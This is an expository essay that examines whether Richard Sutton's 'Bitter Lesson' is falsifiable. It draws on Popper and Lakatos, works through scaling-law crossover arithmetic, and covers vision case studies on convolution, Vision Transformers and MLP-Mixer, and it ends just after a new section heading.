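# Whether the Bitter Lesson Is a Falsifiable Empirical Claim

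## Sutton's essay and the idea of falsifiability

The bitter lesson is a thesis about how artificial intelligence improves, named after *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton posted on a personal website on 13 March 2019. Sutton, who works on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Many researchers accept this as a plain reading of the field's history. Others object that no evidence could count against it. Who is right depends on what the essay claims and what makes a claim falsifiable.

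### What the essay argues

Sutton opens with the claim that general methods which exploit computation have proved "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin." As John Cook (2025) remarked in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, one has to read further to learn what they are more effective than. Sutton is comparing them with knowledge-based methods, which are programs whose performance depends mainly on facts or rules that their designers supplied, such as a chess program that relies on a master's advice about pawns.

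Sutton's reason is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, though strictly it describes how many transistors fit on a chip. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A researcher who assumes that computing power will stay constant has few ways to improve a program except to build in more knowledge of the problem, and Sutton says most AI research has been done on that assumption. But far more computation becomes available within a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and researchers whose methods can use it gain the advantage.

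Sutton writes that two methods, search and learning, seem to scale arbitrarily, meaning that more computation makes them better however much they already use. A program that searches works through possible courses of action and their consequences, so a chess program on a faster machine can examine more positions before it moves. A program that learns adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own play, and with more computation it can process more of either.

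Sutton grants that building in knowledge need not conflict with exploiting computation, but he gives three reasons why it does in practice. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other, researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. The first two reasons are about how researchers behave, so they need different evidence from the third, which is about how methods perform.

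At the core of the essay stand four observations, which Sutton presents as historical:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

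Sutton takes his cases from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and tells much the same story of each. He then argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should stop looking for simple ways to write down space, objects or symmetries. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things from experience.

### The vocabulary of learning systems

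Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* defines scaling up a system as enlarging the model and training it on more data with more compute.

Suppose a designer wants a program to learn from a few hundred past rents how to predict a flat's rent from its floor area. The designer chooses a straight line, rent = a + b × area, and leaves the numbers a and b open. The program starts with arbitrary values for a and b, measures how far its predictions are from the recorded rents (the loss, or error), adjusts both numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Neural networks are trained the same way, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of two. *A Falsificationist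 Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes such an algorithm as inferring a prediction rule from observations, arriving step by step at one function from a class of possible functions.

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text and track how that average falls as compute grows.

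Built-in structure, also called inductive bias, is everything that designers fix before learning begins. In the rent example, it is the straight line. If rents really do rise in a straight line, a handful of flats is enough to find a and b, while a more flexible curve would need many more flats to do as well. If rents level off for large flats, the line cannot follow them, and no amount of data will bring the loss below a certain floor. In this case, the flexible curve starts out worse but overtakes the line once there is enough data. This illustrates Sutton's third and fourth observations, which depend on the built-in assumption being wrong or incomplete. When the assumption is right, there may be no crossing point, meaning the amount of compute at which a general method overtakes a knowledge-based one.

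Every learning system has some structure, for instance in the layout of a network (its architecture) and in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers in small downhill steps. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) relays an argument by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári that "more data and less structure wins" is therefore a fallacy.

Three design choices come up often in disputes about the bitter lesson. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so a network doesn't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each corner. Attention computes how much each item in a sequence should influence the processing of every other item. Tokenization splits text into words or fragments of words before a language model processes it.

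### What it takes for a claim to be falsifiable

In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) asked how to tell a scientific theory from one that only looks scientific. He rejected agreement with the evidence as a test, because followers of Freud and Adler in the Vienna of 1919 found confirmation everywhere. Popper could think of no human behaviour that their theories could not interpret, and he came to see what the followers considered a great strength as the theories' weakness. He concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better it is. Confirmations count only when there was a real risk that the theory would fail. Cook found Sutton's essay through an article titled "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson", about a language model from xAI. By Popper's standard, Grok 3's success supports the Bitter Lesson only if a disappointing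 Grok 3 would have counted against it.

A single genuine exception would refute the claim that all planets move as Newton's theory of gravitation requires, because "All As are X" means the same as "No A is not-X", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Such "all" statements are hard to prove, since however many planets fit the theory, the next one might not. Statements that something exists are hard to refute instead. One sighting would prove that there is an undiscovered planet somewhere, but an astronomer who looks and finds nothing has shown only that the planet is not where the telescope pointed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns.

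Sutton's thesis mixes the two forms. Read strictly, it says that for every knowledge-based method there exists some amount of compute at which some general method overtakes it. A single exception would refute this, but no exception can be confirmed, because a knowledge-based method that leads today may still lose at an amount of compute that nobody has tried. The most refutable of the four observations is the one that favours human knowledge. It says that building knowledge in *always* helps in the short term, so one project in which it hurt from the start would refute it.

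In practice, a failed prediction may not refute a theory, because the prediction also rests on other assumptions. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that the solar system contained only seven planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how Adams and Leverrier calculated the position of an eighth planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction. Astronomers tried the same repair, proposing a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun, but Vulcan does not exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity accounted for it.

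The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists cannot test a hypothesis on its own, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. Every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments, the surroundings or the number of planets. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, but the failure alone does not show which. Likewise, a researcher whose general method loses a comparison can blame the training data, the tuning or the size of the computer, and may well be right.

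According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted a new auxiliary assumption to repair a theory if it led to new predictions that could themselves fail. The proposal of an eighth planet met this condition because it gave a calculated position where astronomers could look. The proposal of Vulcan also met it, although astronomers looked for the planet and did not find it. An ad hoc rescue explains the failure away without making any such prediction. For this reason, Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, though he allowed that testability comes in degrees.

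Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought this still too strict. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) observed that scientists do not readily give up a theory when facts contradict it. When Newton's theory first appeared, it could not properly explain the motion of the moon, but its supporters kept it. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its adherents protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. A progressive programme predicts new facts, some of which turn out to be true. Halley, for example, used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet, and it came back after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, adherents only adjust their assumptions to fit facts they already know.

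The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a prediction as novel only if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom had already led people to expect it. Nearly everyone now expects a model to do better with more compute, so by this rule, predicting that improvement alone does not count in favour of the bitter lesson.

### The charge against the thesis

Within about a week of the essay's publication, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. He called the claim that AI now succeeded without humans in the loop "sleight of hand". People had designed the front end of convolutional networks, the celebrated success in image labelling, so that the networks could recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also chose the architecture and the training regime,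 and put what they wanted the system to learn into the labels on the data.

Sutton's text gives such critics some support. He credits the success in computer vision to networks that use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but shortly afterwards he lists symmetries among the things that designers should not build in. Convolution builds in a symmetry, because it treats an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. If convolution had failed, it would have been a good example of researchers building in how they think they see. Large language models, which now dominate the field, are no easier to classify. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes a September 2025 podcast in which Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether such models are a case of the bitter lesson.

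Lakatos had studied a similar manoeuvre in mathematics. According to a conjecture associated with Euler, every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices (corners), edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame, with a hole through the middle, does not. A defender of the conjecture can answer that a picture frame is not a proper polyhedron, and can give the same answer to every later exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the danger as an empty tautology, in which "polyhedron" has come to mean a solid for which V − E + F = 2.

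Critics can say that the term "general method" can be stretched to fit any result. If a system with little human design wins, defenders of the bitter lesson can count it as confirmation. If a system with a great deal of human design wins, they can say that the long run has not arrived yet, and if that system keeps winning, they can call its design general and count it as another confirmation. Sutton's description of general-purpose methods as those that continue to scale as computation grows makes this last step easy, because it comes close to saying that the methods that benefit most from more compute are the ones that benefit most from more compute. If every winner can be called general after the fact, no result in AI research could contradict the bitter lesson.

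## What the thesis claims, and by when

The charge that no result could contradict the bitter lesson holds for some of the things people mean by the phrase and fails for others. At least five claims go by the name:

1. In the past, methods that exploited computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge.
2. General methods will eventually win in every domain.
3. Built-in knowledge makes progress level off and then gets in the way of more.
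4. Researchers should stop building in what they know and should work on methods that can use more computation.
5. Scale is all you need.

Sutton's wording supports the first four. The fifth is a slogan that grew up around the essay.

### Five claims under one name

Sutton presents the lesson as one drawn from 70 years of AI research. Rogers calls this the "soft" reading: approaches that relied on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that relied on computation. Historical evidence could refute this claim. If the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 turned out to have won mainly because of what chess masters had told its designers, Sutton would lose one of his four cases. But an author who already knows the outcomes can find four successes for many theses, so a fairer test would first fix a rule for choosing cases, such as every public AI competition that ran before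 2010, and then count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) states the lesson in a form that such a count could test, saying that approaches that scale with computing power "tend to outperform" those that draw on domain knowledge. A single exception would not refute that claim, but it would be refuted if knowledge-based methods had won most of the time.

Elsewhere Sutton makes a forecast: "The only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He gives no date and doesn't limit the claim to particular domains, so it covers even problems that nobody has worked on yet. A single domain in which a knowledge-based method kept its lead however far compute grew would refute the forecast, but people would first have to agree on which domains count. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, points out in his rough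 notes on the essay that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He also says that algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than Moore's law has in integer factorization, the problem of splitting a whole number into primes. A defender of the forecast can answer that these are not AI problems. Nielsen thinks this defines the difficulty away, because "AI problem" then means a problem on which explicit human understanding does badly.

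Danilo Rezende of the AI company DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the lesson applies more to domains where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This milder limit makes the forecast easier to test if someone lists those domains beforehand, but the forecast no longer covers every domain.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes a forecast that is easier to check because it concerns one domain, protein folding (the problem of working out the shape a protein takes). It predicts that as scaling continues, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them. The forecast would be wrong if each better generation of folding systems needed as much biochemistry from its designers as the last. A best system that did nothing but fold proteins would not refute it, because the paper distinguishes knowing a lot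 about a domain from concentrating on it, and predicts that concentration will remain useful.

The causal claim comes from Sutton's third observation, that built-in knowledge "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". Sutton still holds this view. Hu (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, that Sutton told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that hard-coding human knowledge into AI hinders its development in the long run. He said that even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are just contents of this particular world, and that designers should leave an agent to discover such regularities for itself.

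Researchers can test this claim by training two versions of a system, one with a given piece of knowledge and one without, and comparing them at larger and larger budgets. If the version with the knowledge keeps its advantage at every budget tested, neither a plateau nor an obstacle has appeared in that range. If the two versions end up level, the knowledge has become useless. It has become harmful only if the version with the knowledge ends up worse, which is the result Sutton's word "inhibits" requires. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) proves something weaker. In its formal model of learning, conceptual knowledge makes up for scarce data, and its value first rises, then falls past a threshold, and vanishes once data are abundant. At that point the knowledge is useless but not yet harmful. The theorem also concerns the amount of data, which does not grow just because a lab buys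 more chips.

As advice, the lesson is neither true nor false, but it can still be bad advice. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) reports that researchers who work on the leading language models routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation. They use the answer as a proxy for whether the idea will work or is even worth pursuing. One could test the proxy by having researchers rate a hundred proposals before anyone tries them, and checking after an agreed number of years whether the highly rated ones did better. If they did no better than the rest, the advice would be useless as a filter, regardless of the lesson's record in chess and Go.

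The value of the advice also depends on who receives it. A team with three years of funding may do best to build in everything it knows, even if general methods will overtake every such system within twenty years. Nielsen suspects that combining the two approaches often works better than using either alone, and treats the lesson as a heuristic, not as an argument that holds in all circumstances.

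Rogers calls "scale is all you need" the "hard" reading, and she doubts that many researchers in language processing are seriously committed to it. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, a dissertation on efficient computer vision, describes it as a popular belief that arose after the essay, through a misinterpretation by either Sutton or his readers. The essay itself suggests that computation also needs a suitable method. Sutton writes that hand-built knowledge proved a waste of researchers' time when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, also reads the essay as calling for techniques that use compute effectively and scalably, rather than for throwing as much compute as possible at a problem.

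The evidence needed to refute the slogan depends on the meaning of "all". If it means that nothing except scale affects performance, then two systems of the same size that perform differently refute it, and Walton reports that newer small models often beat older large ones by a wide margin. A believer can retreat to the claim that existing methods would reach any level of performance in the end, if less efficiently. Walton objects that after a certain point new training examples mostly resemble old ones and rare cases stay rare, just as later darts thrown at a board land close to darts already there. The objection has force for any particular budget, but someone who says that scale will be enough "in the end" has not specified a budget.

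### Sliding from a strong claim to a weak one

The bitter lesson can be read as a claim about past research, that methods which scale tend to win, or as advice about which projects to pursue. Suppose a team wants to build the known symmetries of physics into a network that simulates molecules, and a reviewer follows the advice and rejects the project. When the team answers that the symmetries plainly help, the reviewer agrees and defends only the historical claim. The team can accept that claim and still object to the rejection, because a tendency in past cases is a reason to reject this project only if the project resembles those cases and the general method is likely to win soon enough to matter.

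Philosophers call this manoeuvre a motte-and-bailey, after a castle with a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend and a dull tower that is easy to defend. It need not be dishonest, because people learn the phrase "bitter lesson" from writers who mean different things by it. In *Bitter Economics*, the investor Martin Casado (2025) draws from Sutton's essay the rule that it is best to choose brute-force compute over clever algorithms or clever engineering. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which also cites Sutton, argues for specialised systems and adds that this does not dispute the bitter lesson. A reader who learned the lesson from Casado and defends it with "tend to outperform" has switched to a different claim, perhaps without noticing.

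Sutton's evidence is historical, but he wants readers to learn from it that building in how we think we think "does not work in the long run", which is also a claim about the future. Inferring the future from the past is not necessarily a mistake, but here it assumes, among other things, that computation will keep getting cheaper and that the next domain will resemble chess more than pocket calculators. Evidence about chess, Go, speech and vision bears on these assumptions only indirectly.

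The historical claim implies nothing definite for the molecule project. If the forecast is right, some method without the symmetries will one day overtake the team's network. If the causal claim is right, the network's gains will flatten as its compute grows, and the team could start checking this year. If scale is all you need, the team could have kept its algorithm unchanged and bought more chips instead.

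### What "ultimately" leaves open

The forecast is the version that most needs a date. Let K stand for a knowledge-based method, G for a general one, and E(C) for the error that a method makes when it has an amount of compute C. The forecast then has this form:

For every K there is some G and some amount C₀ such that, at every C above C₀, E_G(C) < E_K(C).

As with the undiscovered planet, no finite record can refute this forecast, because C₀ may always lie beyond the largest budget anyone has tried, or G may be a method nobody has invented. A finite record cannot prove the forecast either, because the formula requires the general method to stay ahead permanently, and one that has moved ahead at 10^26 FLOPs might fall behind again at 10^30.

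The formula also allows a case that Sutton is unlikely to have intended. Suppose designers produce a better knowledge-based method every five years, and general methods take ten years to overtake each one. Every knowledge-based method eventually loses, as the forecast requires. Yet the best system at any given time is a knowledge-based one, so building such systems is not a waste of time. Sutton's claim of "colossal waste" also requires that general methods catch up quickly compared with the pace at which designers improve knowledge-based ones.

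Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately", which could mean 5 years, 20 or 100. Without a time frame, he says, the claim offers no guidance, because it leaves open whether domain knowledge, computation or a hybrid of the two will do best over the next five to ten years. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi from nothing but the rules by playing against itself. Nielsen suggests, while admitting it is only a guess, that the same approach would have lost badly to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. If so, a chess programmer who followed the lesson in the 1990s and skipped hand-built features would have lost to Deep Blue, even though that approach later succeeded.

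The essay hints at a time scale with its phrase "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", which suggests something like five years and certainly not a hundred. But the phrase is about when the computation arrives. Sutton does not say that the general method takes the lead at the same moment, and his own cases took much longer. Go followed chess by 20 years, and in language processing, he writes, statistics and computation came to dominate "gradually over decades". A reader could treat the hint as a deadline, but would then have to say that Go missed it.

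A deadline makes the forecast falsifiable. The molecule team's reviewer might predict that, by the end of 2031, a network without any built-in physical symmetries will make smaller errors on this test than today's best symmetric network. The two sides would have to agree on the test and the list of forbidden symmetries in advance, or they would argue afterward about whether the winner was really general. They would also have to agree that the forecast was wrong if no such network succeeded by the deadline, rather than attribute the failure to a lack of effort.

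The deadline can be an amount of compute instead of a date. A date mixes a claim about methods with a forecast about chips and budgets, so if chips stopped getting cheaper, the reviewer could lose the bet even though the general method was improving with compute as expected. A limit of, say, 10^26 FLOPs removes that forecast from the claim. A researcher planning the next five years will still want the date.

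### When the curves cross

How long the deadline should be depends on how fast the two methods improve. Researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of its compute, so each tenfold increase in compute divides the error by the same factor. They call the fitted formula a scaling law. If both methods follow scaling laws, we can write the general method's error as A·C^(−α) and the knowledge-based method's as B·C^(−β), where C is compute measured as a multiple of the amount at which the methods were first compared. At C = 1, the errors are A and B. On logarithmic axes each error is a straight line, and the exponents α and β measure how steeply the lines fall. The interesting case is when the general method starts out worse (A > B) but improves faster (α > β).

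The methods are level when

A·C^(−α) = B·C^(−β).

Multiplying both sides by C^α and dividing by B gives A/B = C^(α−β), and so the crossing point is

C* = (A/B)^(1/(α−β)).

The general method stays ahead at every budget above this amount, as the forecast requires. If the two slopes are equal, the lines never cross, and the knowledge-based method keeps the same proportional lead. If the knowledge-based method's slope is steeper, its lead grows.

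If a general method starts with twice its rival's error (A/B = 2) and the slopes differ by 0.05, it catches up at 2^20, or about a million, times the starting compute. If the slopes differ by 0.01, it catches up at 2^100, or about 10^30, times the starting compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, that takes 10 years in the first case and 50 in the second. The two cases would be hard to tell apart on a graph. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the ratio of the general method's error to its rival's by about 11 percent in the first case and about 2 percent in the second.

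Fourfold growth is a slightly cautious figure for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that this research group updated in November, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of four to six. But these runs grew mainly because companies spent more on them. Training costs rose 3.5 times a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips rose only 1.49 times a year. (Multiplied together, the two come to about 5.2, close to the total.) Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, so the growth rate that fits it best is the lowest one. The waiting times for a rival with half the error come out as follows:

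| If compute grows each year by | Basis for the rate | Slopes differ by 0.05 | Slopes differ by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Training runs of leading language models | 8.6 years | 43 years |
| 4 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10 years | 50 years |
| 2.5 times | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 15 years | 76 years |
| 1.49 times | Chip performance per dollar | 35 years | 174 years |

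The top row is unlikely to hold for decades. If a training run costs $100 million now and costs keep growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, an equivalent run in 8.6 years will cost nearly $5 trillion. Epoch AI expects the top labs to use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. Nielsen guessed that computing power per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. A millionfold improvement would be just enough for a slope difference of 0.05, but far too little for 0.01.

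The wait can also be much shorter than the table suggests, because many comparisons start small. If a university group compares two methods at 10^20 FLOPs, a million times more is 10^26, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times that. The group could therefore run the larger comparison now if somebody paid for it. But a factor of 10^30 is out of reach from any starting point. Even if the first comparison had used a single arithmetic operation, the crossing would need over two thousand times the compute of the largest known run, so a thesis that comes true only at that scale can't help anyone choose a method.

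If Sutton's phrase "slightly longer than a typical research project" is read as a deadline, running the calculation backwards gives the difference in slopes needed to meet it. With fivefold annual growth, compute increases about 3,100 times in five years, and the slopes would have to differ by about 0.086 for a general method to overtake a rival that starts with half its error. On a fixed budget, with chips improving 1.49 times a year, compute grows only about sevenfold, and the difference would have to be about 0.35. Read this way, the phrase is a claim about slopes, which researchers can measure.

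Sutton also claims that general methods win "by a large margin", but at the crossing point the margin is zero. In the example with a slope difference of 0.05, fourfold annual growth in compute brings the methods level after 10 years, and it takes another 10 before the general method has half its rival's error. If new ideas also lower the knowledge-based method's error by about 7 percent a year, beyond its gains from compute, the general method in this example never catches up. With a slope difference of 0.01, an improvement of 1.4 percent a year is enough to keep it from catching up. New ideas can also improve the general method, in which case what matters is which side's ideas come faster.

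Crossings like this can make small experiments misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little or even do harm at small scales but help more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a network for each input, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested it only at the smaller scale might drop it. This is a good argument for the habit Karpathy describes of asking how well an idea will work with more compute, and not only how well it works today.

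All these calculations assume that both errors keep falling towards zero. Sutton's word "plateaus" suggests instead that the knowledge-based method's error has a floor, as the straight line's did when rents levelled off for large flats. Its error is then B·C^(−β) + F, where F is the part that no amount of compute removes. If the general method's error has no floor, it will eventually drop below F, so the general method must win whatever the slopes, at the latest when C reaches (A/F)^(1/α).

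Suppose that both slopes are 0.1, that A = 2 and B = 1, and that the rival's floor is 0.5. At the start, the general method's error is 2 and its rival's is 1.5. The two errors are equal when 2·C^(−0.1) = C^(−0.1) + 0.5, so C^(−0.1) = 0.5 and C = 2^10, or 1,024. If compute grows fourfold each year, that takes five years. Without the floor, the errors would never cross, because the slopes are equal.

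General methods can have floors too. Writers are not perfectly predictable, so no method, including a language model, can reduce its error in predicting the next word of a text below a certain level. The outcome depends on whether the knowledge-based method's floor is higher than the general method's. It probably will be if the designers built in something false, or something true only of small flats. If they built in something exactly true, the knowledge adds no floor of its own, and the general method can win only by having a steeper slope.

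A floor is hard to detect while the curve is still far above it. In the example, the knowledge-based method's apparent slope is about 0.064 over the first tenfold increase in compute and about 0.059 over the second. If the measurements were slightly noisy, a researcher could easily mistake this curve for a straight line that falls indefinitely.

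## Convolution, attention and tokenization: what was removed and what stayed

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 15,000 times in total, so if a built-in structure holds systems back, systems without it have had time to overtake those that use it. Convolution, attention and tokenization are useful cases because in each, designers fix something about pictures or text before learning begins, and researchers have tried to do without all three.

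### Convolution

A network layer can compute one new number for each of the 10,000 positions in a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. If the layer is fully connected, every new number depends on every pixel, so the layer has 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, adjustable weights. A convolutional layer has far fewer because its designers assume two things about pictures. The first is that nearby pixels matter most (locality), so each new number depends only on the 3-by-3 square of pixels around its position. This leaves nine weights per position, or 90,000 in all. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so every position uses the same nine weights (weight sharing), which reduces the total to nine.

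At each position, the layer multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights and adds the results. If the weights in each row are −1, 0 and 1, the sum is large wherever the picture goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, so the layer detects vertical edges. If an object moves to the right, the layer's output moves with it, a property called equivariance. The network learns the nine weights rather than using ones chosen by designers, and a real layer has dozens of such detectors.

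Convolution assumes locality and weight sharing, and both assumptions can be wrong. Smerity, in *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering*, gives the example of the video game DotA 2, where the map and the health and gold counters have fixed places on the screen. Training every detector to read those numbers anywhere on the screen would be wasteful, but a convolutional network has no way to stop sharing its weights. A fully connected layer could in principle learn locality by setting the weights of distant pixels to zero, though it would need much more data and time. Smerity knew of no standard way for a network to learn weight sharing.

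Convolution had itself replaced a good deal of human design. The convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its first layer learned edge detectors much like those programmers used to write by hand.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of what convolution had built in. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch (256 pixels in three colours) by a table of learned weights to get one vector, then adds another learned vector for the patch's position. These vectors go into a transformer, the attention-based network used in language models, where any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. At the start of training, nothing in the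 network indicates which patches are neighbours.

The team first trained its models on one of three collections of labelled pictures, then trained them further on ImageNet and measured the percentage of ImageNet pictures they labelled correctly:

| Pictures in the first round of training | Smaller model (86 million weights) | Larger model (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 |
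| 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 |

With 1.3 million pictures, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and both were a few points behind convolutional networks of similar size. The order changed as the data grew. In a separate test on subsets of the largest collection, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computational cost with 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million. This crossing point is like the one for the rent predictors, but measured in data rather than compute.

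The Vision Transformer also used compute more efficiently when trained on all 303 million pictures. It reached 87.1 percent accuracy with 1,567 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), while a convolutional network needed 3,306 to reach 87.2 percent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias." The blogger Nottingham lists the paper among five examples of the bitter lesson and says it proved that such built-in assumptions "can be bought with scale".

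The same experiments included hybrids, in which a convolutional network processed the picture before the transformer did. Convolution helped at small compute budgets. One hybrid reached 84.9 percent with 106 exaFLOPs, while a pure transformer reached 84.2 percent with 224. At about 1,600 exaFLOPs, both reached 87.1 percent, so convolution neither helped nor hurt at that scale.

The network could also learn how image patches were arranged. On a quick test with five labelled examples per category, a Vision Transformer scored 61.4 percent without position vectors and 64.2 percent with learned vectors that treated the patches as a single sequence. Vectors that encoded rows and columns did no better, at 64.0 percent. After training with the single sequence, patches in the same row or column had similar vectors even though rows and columns were not encoded. This is close to Sutton's advice that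 designers leave room for the system to discover things.

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) then removed attention too. Its network alternates between two small fully connected networks, one mixing the numbers within a patch and the other mixing the same feature across all patches. It reached 87.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet after training on the 300 million pictures, against 88.6 for the best Vision Transformer. When trained on ImageNet alone, it was three points behind a transformer of the same size, so once again the network with fewer built-in assumptions needed more data.

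Mixer kept some built-in structure. It uses the same weights for every patch, and Tolstikhin and colleagues describe it as a very special convolutional network. To test how much it depended on the layout of pictures, they scrambled every image in the same way before training. Shuffling the patches, and the pixels within each patch, made no difference to Mixer. When they scattered the pixels across the whole image, its accuracy fell by about 45 percent, and that of a convolutional network by about 75 percent. Mixer therefore still relied on the designers' decision to group neighbouring pixels into patches.

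Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) defended convolution in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pointed out that most papers had compared Vision Transformers with old convolutional networks, and that nobody had given a convolutional network as much compute as the best transformers got. So they took a purely convolutional design from 2021, left it unchanged and trained it on 4 billion labelled pictures. Its error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a scaling law predicts, with no sign of a plateau at the scale where convolution was supposed to have lost. After about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, it reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and 90.4 percent with an extra trick in the final stage of training. Transformers had scored 90.2 percent with an estimated 120,000 core-hours and 90.45 percent with 280,000. The comparison isn't perfectly fair,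 since the convolutional design suited that generation of chips especially well and the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the training dataset.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Nottingham had meant something different by the bitter lesson, since he saw it in the defeat of convolution, and Smith and colleagues found that convolution had not been defeated. The tie between the designs supports the view that scale matters more than architecture, but it counts against Sutton's claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off and that such knowledge then hinders further progress.

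Designers continued to mix the two approaches. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that competed well with the best transformers of the time. By then, according to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), later transformers had brought back locality and processing at several scales, two things the original Vision Transformer had dropped, to make attention computationally practical for tasks in which a network must label every pixel.

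Leading developers, however, now mostly use the plain Vision Transformer for their largest vision systems. The main model in Meta's *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a Vision Transformer with 7 billion weights. Meta also offers small convolutional networks, trained to imitate the large model, for users with less computing power. Google's Gemma 4 open models process images with Vision Transformers of up to 550 million weights (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The image network of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open model, has 27 layers and works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026).

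The popularity of Vision Transformers doesn't prove that they are the best choice. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared image networks by swapping them into the same vision-language model, with all of them trained on the same pictures at the same resolution. The strongest was a state-space model, which passes information along a sequence in a running summary, rather than a convolutional network or a transformer. Smith and colleagues suggested that transformers have the practical advantage of letting developers use similar parts for text, images and sound.

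### Removing the image network

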